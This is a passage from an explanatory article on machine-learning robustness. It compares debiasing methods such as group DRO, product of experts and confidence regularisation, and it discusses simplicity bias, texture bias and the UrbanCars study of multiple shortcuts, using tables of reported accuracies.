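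The self-trained model never receives the earrings input, so at least 0.7 points of the one-point loss were avoidable. It also kept nearly all the gain for people who wore only earrings, although the linear theory predicts that it would copy the original model's errors. (The photographs still show the earrings, so removing the extra input does not hide the feature completely.)

The second dataset contained Wikipedia comments to be classified as toxic or not, with 500 labelled examples. Masking identity terms such as "gay" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and self-training raised it to 89.6%. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable on that test set, because the same comment can be toxic about one group and harmless about another, and because annotators had labelled some harmless mentions of an identity as toxic.

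The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of this work gives a remedy for each cause of lost accuracy. If the core features are too noisy, the remedy is better measurements, such as sharper images. If removing the spurious feature damages the core features, the remedy is to remove it more carefully. If the training data leave some directions uncovered, the remedy is more varied data, which can include unlabelled examples. In Khani and Liang's experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as they added labelled examples.

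### Where reweighting methods lose accuracy

Most debiasing methods leave the spurious feature in the input and change how much each training example counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs a group label for every training example. It starts with a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average loss of each group in a small batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss.
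3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

When training minimizes worst-group loss, the groups with the highest loss soon dominate, whatever their size. Suppose an update raises accuracy by one point on a worst group with 2.5% of the data and lowers it by two points on a group with 47.5%. In-distribution accuracy falls by more than 0.9 points, yet the update counts as progress. Two models with the same worst-group loss also score equally on this objective, even if one is much better on every other group, which is one source of avoidable accuracy loss.

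A large network can fit every training example, which brings all the group losses close to zero, so the group weights hardly matter. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping, but these can also prevent the network from learning the large groups as well as it could.

The size of the loss depends on the data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples in one version of a synthetic dataset but lowered accuracy on the majority. In another version, it corrected many minority examples and kept majority accuracy high.

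Plain reweighting sets each example's weight in advance, in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 21 times as much as the average image, so the model depends heavily on the peculiarities of those few photographs. The effective sample size of the 4,795 images is about 650 by a standard formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

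Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. That leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. With equal groups, the network can no longer rely on the background for most images and memorise a small group of exceptions. But the discarded images could also have helped it learn to recognise birds. If a network trained from scratch recognises the bird in 97% of images when trained on all the data, but in only 90% when trained on the subsample, subsampling has lost seven percentage points that it could have kept.

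Just Train Twice does not need group labels in training. It trains a standard model briefly, collects the examples that this model misclassifies, and trains a second model in which those examples count many times more. But the first model also misclassifies examples with wrong labels, so these get extra weight too. Suppose the background matches the true label in 95% of images, 2% of the recorded labels are wrong, and the first model follows the background exactly. That model then misclassifies 6.8% of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels.

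A related method, Learning from Failure, trains a biased network and a debiased one together. For each example, the debiased network's weight is the biased network's loss divided by the sum of the two networks' losses, so examples on which the biased network has low loss get little weight. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Debiasing* that the biased network also learns the core feature, so it has low loss on many useful examples, which then get little weight in training. They disrupt the core feature while training the biased network by shuffling the patches of each image or the words of each sentence.

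### Product of experts and the loss on MNLI

In language tasks, researchers often knew the shortcut in advance, as they did with word overlap in MNLI. In 2019, three research groups independently proposed a correction called product-of-experts training. It first trains a weak "bias model" that receives only the suspect features, such as the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Then it trains the main model through a combined prediction:

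combined probabilities = softmax(log main model's probabilities + log bias model's probabilities)

Softmax turns the sums back into probabilities that add up to one. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose an untrained main model gives each of the three MNLI labels a probability of one third. The training signal on the correct label's score is one minus that label's predicted probability, so it is 0.67 for the main model alone. If the bias model gives the correct label 90%, the combined prediction also gives it 90%, and the signal shrinks to 0.10. If the bias model gives the correct label only 5%, the signal grows to 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from sentence pairs for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

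Debiasing can lose accuracy when the model learns little from the examples that training plays down. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) found that a product-of-experts model's lost accuracy on MNLI came largely from such examples. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor score on HANS.

They compared the method with BERT after standard training, which averaged 61.1% across all HANS pairs, including those where the word-overlap rule gives the right answer. Product of experts raised the score to 69.2% but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Learned-mixin, a variant that learns how much to use the bias model on each example, kept its accuracy on MNLI but reached only 64.9% on HANS. When learned-mixin targeted a different shortcut, words in the second sentence that give away the label, its MNLI accuracy fell from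 84.3% to 80.5%. Utama and colleagues asked whether such methods improved language understanding or exchanged one bias for another. They argued that a model whose understanding had improved should still get the easy examples right.

Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but teaches less confidence on those that the shortcut can solve:

1. Train a bias model on the suspect features, and let β be the probability it gives to the correct label of an example.
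2. Train a "teacher" with standard training, and record its probabilities for each example.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, then rescale them to add up to one.
4. Train a new model of the same design to reproduce the rescaled probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 90%, 6% and 4%. If β = 0.1, the targets become about 87%, 8% and 5%. If β = 0.8, they become about 47%, 28% and 25%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the new model still learns which answer is best, but it gains less from relying on word overlap.

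This raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, a gain of 8 points (7 in the paper's abstract), while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The table compares this result with those of a later paper, *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

| Study | Method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Standard training | 84.3% | 61.1% |
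| | Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| | Copying the teacher without rescaling | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Standard training | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.1% | 65.5% |
| | Product of experts | 82.8% | 68.1% |
| | Product of experts, calibrated bias model | 84.1% | 70.7% |

Self-distillation, in which a model copies an unaltered teacher, accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained on HANS and slightly raises MNLI accuracy. Confidence regularisation scores 0.3 points lower on MNLI than this stronger baseline, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs.

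The method was also less effective than product of experts against some shortcuts. On MNLI examples that a model cannot solve from the second sentence alone, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3%, while product of experts reached 79.8%. On Quora Question Pairs, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy with the method fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on duplicate pairs and from 92.5% to 91.5% on the others.

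Utama and colleagues trace that failure to the data. Word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the Quora training examples, and the bias model was correct with more than 80% confidence on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the rescaled targets were therefore nearly uniform, and the model learned little from them. After they added 2,500 pairs that shared many words but mostly differed in meaning to the training set, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on a test set of such pairs, compared with 71.6% for standard training on the same data. A modest number of examples that break the shortcut may therefore recover some of the accuracy that debiasing seems to lose.

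### Calibrating the bias model

Xiong and colleagues found a different fault in product of experts. Its bias models were badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. In the two-feature model of birds and backgrounds, ideal training makes the main model's log odds equal the log odds from all the features minus those of the bias model. If the features err independently and the bias model is well calibrated, the subtraction removes exactly the background's weight and leaves the bird's unchanged.

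Suppose the bird indicates the correct label 90% of the time and the background does so 80% of the time. Their weights are 2.20 and 1.39, so the best rule already follows the bird and ignoring the background costs no accuracy. Now suppose the bias model claims 98% confidence instead of 80%. Its log odds are 3.89. When the bird and the background both indicate "waterbird", the main model's log odds are

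2.20 + 1.39 − 3.89 = −0.30

and it predicts "landbird". The features agree on 74% of the images, and the debiased model gets nearly all of those wrong. In real data some core features are much clearer than others, so overconfidence does most damage on the unclear examples. Xiong and colleagues prove the general rule, which is that in-distribution errors appear when the bias model's confidence in the best label exceeds that label's true probability given the whole input.

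They therefore adjusted the bias model's confidence before training the main model. One method divides the bias model's scores by a single number, and the other fits a more flexible correction, which usually worked better. With the flexible correction, product of experts recovered 1.3 of the 1.4 points it had lost on MNLI, so most of that loss was avoidable. It also gained another 2.6 points on HANS, though HANS scores varied by several points between runs.

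Calibration does not always recover in-distribution accuracy. The bias model for words in the second sentence was underconfident, so calibration made it more confident, and MNLI accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.7%. This is consistent with the theory. Calibration also lowered learned-mixin's HANS score from 65.5% to 62.7%, but learned-mixin does not meet the theory's assumptions. Results on image classification were inconsistent.

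### Average and worst-group accuracy in recent comparisons

Kuang and colleagues' results on three datasets mostly fit the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy that Ye and colleagues described, but the results also show that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training? | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
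|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 95.8% / 45.6% | 80.1% / 76.4% | 92.1% / 50.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 80.5% / 73.1% | 80.5% / 73.0% | 91.3% / 59.5% |
| Just Train Twice with shuffled inputs | No | 86.9% / 81.6% | 81.6% / 75.7% | 91.6% / 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 92.0% / 91.5% | 82.1% / 78.7% | 83.9% / 80.2% |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy by 15 points compared with standard training. Shuffling the first model's inputs recovered 6.4 of those points without group labels, and also raised worst-group accuracy. Group DRO did better on both measures, but it used group labels. Its average accuracy was still 3.8 points below standard training's, and these results don't show whether a better method could recover the remaining points.

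On MNLI, group DRO had higher average and worst-group accuracy than standard training, so improving robustness does not always require giving up accuracy. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy by 29 points but lowered average accuracy by 8 points.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, also tested group DRO on CivilComments, but with word counts instead of a pretrained language model. They compared group DRO with a new objective that adds a penalty for the highest losses on individual comments and leaves the most unusual comments out of training.

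| Classifier | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Standard training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Linear | Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Linear | New objective | 82.8% | 51.6% |
| Small neural network | Group DRO | 85.6% | 42.5% |
| Small neural network | New objective | 82.9% | 48.5% |

With a linear classifier, the new objective had higher worst-group and average accuracy than group DRO, so group DRO's accuracy loss was at least 5.8 points larger than necessary. With a small neural network on the same features, the new objective still did better on the worst group but did worse on average. Whether one method loses accuracy unnecessarily compared with another can therefore depend on the model.

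Roughly nine in ten CivilComments examples are non-toxic, so a classifier that never predicts "toxic" could have about the same average accuracy as one trained the standard way. Much of the drop in average accuracy from debiasing may therefore come from correcting for this class imbalance, and would occur even if the comments mentioned no identities.

### How evaluation can create or hide a trade-off

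Debiasing can lose accuracy without improving robustness on a benchmark where the spurious correlation was never the main difficulty. Bell and colleagues measured how much reweighting helps by training one network in the standard way and another with reweighting, then comparing the probabilities they gave to the correct labels in the worst group. The logarithm of the ratio, *K*, is positive if reweighting helps. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting made predictions for the worst group worse on NICO++, so a method that loses average accuracy there may gain no robustness in return.

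This helps explain why benchmarks disagree about the best method. Bell and colleagues suggest computing *K* for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. In six of eight tests, this gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. But they selected and ranked methods by worst-group accuracy alone, so two methods with equal scores could differ greatly in how much average accuracy they lost.

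Benchmarks also tend to contain unusually strong biases. Kuang and colleagues define the magnitude of a bias as how far a feature shifts the distribution of labels, and its prevalence as the share of examples with a feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 1 in the standard benchmarks, but 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments.

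Debiasing methods designed for strong biases can greatly reduce accuracy when the bias is weak or absent. On Colored MNIST with a strong bias, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 53.4% to 64.6%. With a weak and rare bias, it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 69.7%, and with no bias in the training data, from 94.1% to 70.2%. Shuffling the biased network's inputs brought accuracy in the unbiased case back to 93.2%, so nearly all of that loss was avoidable. On small photographs with added corruptions, shuffling recovered only 5 of the 16 points lost on unbiased data.

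Different baselines can make the same result look like a gain or a loss. For standard training on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy is 63.7% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), 59.0% in *UNMASK* (2026) and 50.9% in Kuang and colleagues' comparison. A method that scored 60% would beat the last two baselines but not the first. Researchers also divide the comments into 16 groups in some comparisons and 4 in others.

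Tuning also affects how much accuracy a method loses. Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks this use separately in its tables, so readers can more easily see how much information each method had. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy favours strong debiasing, even if a slightly weaker setting would have kept much more average accuracy. Choosing them by average accuracy can make a method seem to lose little accuracy when it is barely debiasing.

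An untuned method can also look worse than it is. HANS has no separate validation set, so Utama and colleagues ran learned-mixin with its default setting, and it might have lost less accuracy with a better one. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by plotting average and worst-group accuracy for 21 settings of their new objective. With such a plot for each method, readers can compare average accuracy at the same worst-group accuracy instead of relying on the one setting each researcher chose.

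## Do several failures of a model share one cause?

Group DRO, product of experts and similar methods each target one known or suspected shortcut. If that shortcut is only one effect of a deeper fault, correcting the fault could remove several failures at once and perhaps avoid the loss of accuracy. The best-developed candidate is simplicity bias, which *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) linked to four failures: reliance on spurious features, vulnerability to adversarial attacks (small changes to an input, chosen to make the model err), overconfidence, and lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

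### Linear features, slabs and MNIST–CIFAR

It is hard to say which features of a photograph are simple, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they know exactly how simple each feature is. Each example has 50 features, and any one of them is enough to predict whether the example's label is positive or negative.

- In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1. One threshold at zero separates them.
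- In a slab feature, the two classes alternate along the line. A 3-slab feature has the negative examples in the middle and the positive ones on both sides, so it takes two thresholds to separate them. A 5-slab feature takes four, and a 7-slab feature takes six.

The fewer thresholds a feature needs, the simpler it is. The main dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features.

To find out whether a trained network relied on a feature, they replaced the feature's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example. The new values still look normal but carry no information about the label. The network depended on the feature if performance falls to chance, and ignored it if performance doesn't change.

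The networks relied only on the linear feature. Randomising it reduced them to chance, while randomising all 49 slab features at once left their scores essentially unchanged. The same happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, several optimisers and activation functions, dropout, and different scales of initial weights. Even with 249 slab features and one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples once the linear feature was removed.

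The same happened with images. Each MNIST–CIFAR image stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars, and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. The photographs alone are enough for 95.4% accuracy, but four standard image networks did not use them. Randomising the digits reduced the networks' scores for ranking the two classes to between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Randomising the photographs had no effect.

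Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens in a small network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and a lot of noise. The slab feature is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones, so it averages 0 in both classes. Early in training, the +1 examples push a hidden unit's weight on the slab feature one way and the −1 examples push it back by almost the same amount. The net push is roughly proportional to the weight itself, which is still tiny. But every example pushes the weight on the linear feature in the same direction. After a fixed number of steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on the linear feature are about √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, where *d* is the number of inputs.

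### How one bias could produce four failures

A network with an extreme simplicity bias will rely on a spurious feature if that feature is the simplest one. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. For example, a plain background is often simpler than the animal in front of it, so the network would ignore the animal even if the animal predicted the label equally well.

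A model's vulnerability to adversarial attack depends on how far an attacker has to move the input to change the prediction. Suppose that 50 features each equal +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. If the model adds them all up, a positive example scores 50, and the shortest way to bring that to zero is to lower every feature by 1, a total distance of √50, or about 7.1. If the model uses only one feature, a distance of 1 is enough. In the experiments, attacks that used a single change for all inputs put more than 99% of that change into the simplest feature. Different kinds of network had learned the same feature, so they were vulnerable to essentially the same attack.

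The third failure is overconfidence. These networks gave the same scores whether 49 features agreed with the fiftieth or contradicted it. A classifier should be less confident when they contradict it.

To test whether the bias can lower accuracy, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with 7-slab features that predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the noisy feature. Their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had memorised many of the exceptions, much as large networks do on Waterbirds. A rule based on the 7-slab features would have avoided the loss of about five points, so correcting the bias here would raise both in-distribution accuracy and robustness.

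### Can the failures be separated?

Shah and colleagues then tried two standard remedies. The first was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. When they used a noisier linear feature that could predict only 75% of labels, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, because every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, different networks learned different ones, and ensembles did improve accuracy. An ensemble therefore helps with simplicity bias only if several features are equally simple.

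The second remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked inputs. On MNIST–CIFAR it raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to 98–99% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

This result complicates the case for a shared cause, because one of the four failures almost disappeared, at least for attacks of that size, while simplicity bias remained. The networks became more robust by using the digits better, so simplicity bias can't be the only cause of their vulnerability. It may still limit how robust a network can become. In another synthetic dataset, a classifier that used only the ten simpler features could withstand changes of up to 0.30, and using all twenty raised that limit to 0.62. Adversarial training worked up to 0.25 but failed beyond 0.30, where the network would have needed the complex features. Shah and colleagues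 attribute the failure to difficulties with optimisation, so the limit may not come from simplicity bias alone.

They also changed the bias more directly, by taking a network that already used slab features and training it on data with a linear feature. The network ended up using both kinds of feature if they kept its original weights, but only the linear feature if they first mixed those weights half and half with random ones. So what a network learns first can have some lasting effect, though this experiment measured only which features the network used, not the four failures.

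Shah and colleagues only "conjecture" that the same pitfalls occur more widely. Real networks are often less extreme than the ones in these experiments. A network that used only the background on Waterbirds would get nearly every waterbird on land wrong. The standard network described earlier got 60% of its worst group right, so it must have been using the bird to some extent. Photographs also don't come with a count of thresholds, so applying the theory to them requires another way to measure simplicity.

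### Simplicity in later theory

Bombari and Mondelli provide one such measure of spurious reliance for linear regression with many features. They split each input into a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core part. They then replace the core part and keep the spurious part, such as by putting a truck in front of the blue background from an image of a boat, and measure how closely the model's output still follows the old label.

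In their theory, a spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions. A blue background is simple because its pixels change together from one image to the next. They measure simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the feature varies most.

This matters because of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Take one core feature with variance 1 and one spurious feature with variance *v*, and let *c* be the covariance between them. With unlimited data and an effective penalty τ, the weight on the spurious feature is

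*c*τ / ((1 + τ)(*v* + τ) − *c*²)

Without a penalty on large weights, the model gives the spurious feature zero weight and uses only the core feature. With a penalty, splitting the weight between the two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting one large weight on the core feature. A feature that varies more also needs less weight to have the same effect. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and τ = 0.1.

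| Standard deviation of the spurious feature | Its weight | Change in the prediction when it rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The correlation is the same in every row, but the model relies more on the spurious feature when that feature varies more.

Bombari and Mondelli tested the idea on photographs of boats and trucks. They spread the variation in the backgrounds more evenly over many directions, which makes the background harder to learn. Reliance on the background fell, and in-distribution error rose.

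Large models may behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli proved this for random-features models, which pass the input through a large layer of fixed random weights and train only the weights after it. When that layer produces far more features than there are training examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive penalty. The size of the penalty depends on the activation function. It was large enough to produce spurious reliance with tanh, a common choice, but had almost no effect with a function closer to a straight line.

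Their results agree with Shah and colleagues about spurious reliance but differ about in-distribution accuracy. In the slab experiments, relying on the simplest feature lowered in-distribution accuracy because the networks did not use better features that they could have learned. In the regression theory, with enough data, the penalty that minimises in-distribution error lies in a range where spurious reliance is above zero and still rising. The data there are noisy and limited, so a correlated feature helps. Whether correcting simplicity bias raises or lowers in-distribution accuracy therefore depends on which of these situations the real one more closely resembles.

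Simplicity bias can also cause a failure that involves no spurious feature. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that a model may favour whichever class or group is easier to learn, at the expense of the harder ones. Gaps between groups can then widen even in a balanced dataset, where every group has the same number of examples and group is unrelated to label.

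But these three works use "simple" in different senses. Shah and colleagues judge a feature's simplicity by how many thresholds it needs, Bombari and Mondelli judge it by how concentrated the feature's variation is, and Bell and Sagun consider how easy a class or group is for a given model. These properties may often occur together, but an intervention on one might not change the others.

### Texture bias

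Texture bias is another candidate for a shared cause. The evidence for it comes from real photographs, and researchers have tested it more directly. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

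They suspected the training data. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, small patches of texture are often enough to identify the object. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images. They therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes the texture uninformative. When trained and tested on these stylised images, the small-patch network scored only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The share of ResNet-50's choices based on shape rose from 22% to 81%.

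Geirhos and colleagues concluded that relying on shape improves both accuracy and robustness. Their main results for ResNet-50 are below. The corruption error covers 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
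| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The last row seems consistent with a shared cause, since all three measures are better than with standard training. But the 81% figure comes from the network in the second row, whose corruption error was slightly worse than the standard network's. That network did better on all three kinds of noise but much worse on some other corruptions, such as defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6). In a separate set of distortion tests, it beat the standard network on almost everything except blur. A large increase in reliance on shape therefore did not make the network more robust in general.

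The gain in accuracy is also small, at 0.6 points. The network in the last row started from ImageNet-trained weights and was then trained for 45 passes over both sets of images and another 60 over the photographs. Some of the gain may come from this extra training.

Training on stylised images makes texture uninformative, but it also shows the network a much wider variety of images. Mummadi and colleagues, whose edge-map experiment came up earlier, tried to separate these effects. Using 20 ImageNet classes, they trained six copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, each on a different kind of image. Every network except the standard one then had a second stage of training that included ordinary photographs. All six reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences in general ability can't explain the results.

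| Training images | Style varied? | Shape choices (of 100) | Texture choices (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | No | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | Yes | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | Yes | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | Yes | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | Yes | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

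All four networks trained on varied styles were more robust than the two that were not. Robustness did not consistently rise with the number of shape choices. The most robust network made only 22 shape choices, and the network that made the most was seven points less robust.

The edge-map network is also evidence against a version of the original idea in which robustness comes from giving up texture, whether or not the network uses shape instead. Its texture choices fell from 39 to 15, but it became less robust. The most robust network made almost as many texture choices, 13.

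Borrowing styles from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as using paintings, so the paintings were not essential either. Mummadi and colleagues think the benefit comes from strong variation that keeps the images close to natural ones, which would explain why stylised edge maps helped less than stylised photographs.

In a further experiment, they retrained only the scaling and shifting parameters in the standard network's normalisation layers, leaving all its filters fixed. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on them from 43% to 77%. Similar retraining on stylised images raised the number of shape choices on a larger set of 400 images from 63 to 130. The standard network had evidently learned features useful for both tasks, but gave them little weight.

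### Comparisons across many networks

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for the same relationship across 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data, so they differed only in how they were trained. The methods included image augmentation, stylised images, adversarial training and newer training recipes. The researchers compared each network's reliance on shape with its performance on ordinary images, on corrupted or unusually hard photographs, on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and under adversarial attack.

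Reliance on shape did not predict performance in general. The most consistent pattern was that networks that relied more on shape tended to have lower ordinary accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, those that relied more on shape recognized drawings and artistic versions somewhat better, but did not do better on the other robustness tests. Among adversarially trained networks, performance rose and then fell as reliance on shape increased. On artistic versions and under attack, the best of these networks used shape and texture about equally.

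They also tested how much networks rely on coarse or fine detail and which spatial frequencies they are sensitive to. None of these biases explained all four kinds of performance. These results are correlations, so changing one of the biases might still help. The adversarially trained networks also shared nearly all their training settings, so the pattern among them may not hold under other settings.

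Their results on adversarial training also show how separate the failures can be. The table compares three of the networks, all trained with the same recipe but against attacks of different strengths.

| Attacks during training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 18.9% | 40.9% |
| Weak | 75.8% | 40.1% | 42.1% |
| Much stronger | 62.8% | 59.5% | 34.6% |

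Training with weak attacks more than doubled accuracy under attack but barely changed accuracy on corrupted images. Training with stronger attacks raised accuracy under attack further, but made accuracy on corrupted images worse than training without attacks did. Across all 48 networks, accuracy under attack was unrelated to performance on most of the other tests. If the two failures share a cause, adversarial training does not improve accuracy under attack by removing it.

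### Why joint improvement is weak evidence

Researchers often name an intervention after the cause they have in mind, such as "increasing shape bias". If two failures shrink afterwards, this does not show that both came from that cause, because the intervention may also have changed something else. The stylised images, for example, also added variety.

Even the edge-map experiment does not perfectly separate shape from variety. Edge maps also look much less like photographs, which may have hurt robustness for reasons unrelated to shape.

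Failures can also shrink together because the network has become better at the task. Gavrikov and Keuper found that ordinary ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding stylised images and adversarial attacks. More training, more data or a better recipe could improve several kinds of robustness at once without correcting any particular bias. Comparing networks with the same ordinary accuracy, as Mummadi and colleagues did, helps to rule this out.

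Adversarial training on MNIST–CIFAR fixed one failure and left simplicity bias in place, but the failure and the bias may still be related. A failure can have more than one cause, and removing any one of them may be enough to reduce it.

Methods designed to reduce simplicity bias during training face the same problem, because they usually also change the loss, the regularisation or the data. A convincing test would first randomise features to check that the network now relies on more of them. It would then compare that network with one that had the same extra training and regularisation but still relied on the simplest feature. If failures shrank equally in both, the reduction in simplicity bias would not explain the improvement.

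## What happens to the other shortcuts when one is removed?

A photograph usually contains several spurious features that a model can use as shortcuts. If correcting one shortcut also removed a cause they share, the model should rely less on the others too. But Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that correcting one often makes the model do worse when the others are misleading.

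### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. They pasted each car onto an urban background (such as an alley or crosswalk) or a country one (such as a forest or field road), and placed an urban object (such as a stop sign) or a country one (such as a cow) beside it.

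The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, and both fail to match in only 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000. In the test set, neither feature predicts the car.

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the case where both features are misleading. The researchers therefore measured how far accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy in three cases: when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. In the table, a negative number means accuracy is higher than in-distribution accuracy.

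| Method | Labels used in training | In-distribution accuracy | Points lost: background misleads | Points lost: object misleads | Points lost: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
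| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last-layer ensemble | None | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Standard training does well in distribution, but where both features mislead its accuracy is only 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, reduced the background gap when given background labels. But it widened the object gap to 26.9 points, compared with 11.3 for a standard model selected using the same labels. When given object labels, it widened the background gap from 15.4 to 31.4 points.

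Even so, correcting one shortcut helped in the hardest case, where both features mislead. Accuracy there rose from 29.3% to 39.5% with background labels and from 28.8% to 40.8% with object labels. Accuracy fell on images where only the uncorrected feature misleads.

With labels for both features, the gaps shrank together, but in-distribution accuracy fell. It fell most with subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, leaving about 10 images in each of eight groups, or 80 of the original 8,000. Subsampling's small gaps also make it look better than it is. They are almost equal to the last-layer ensemble's, but where both features are misleading, subsampling reached only 64.8% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the ensemble.

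The ensemble lost only 0.9 points in distribution, so someone with the same information could have avoided most of the loss from the other two methods. Unlike those methods, the ensemble used outlines of each car and object, which let the researchers edit the images.

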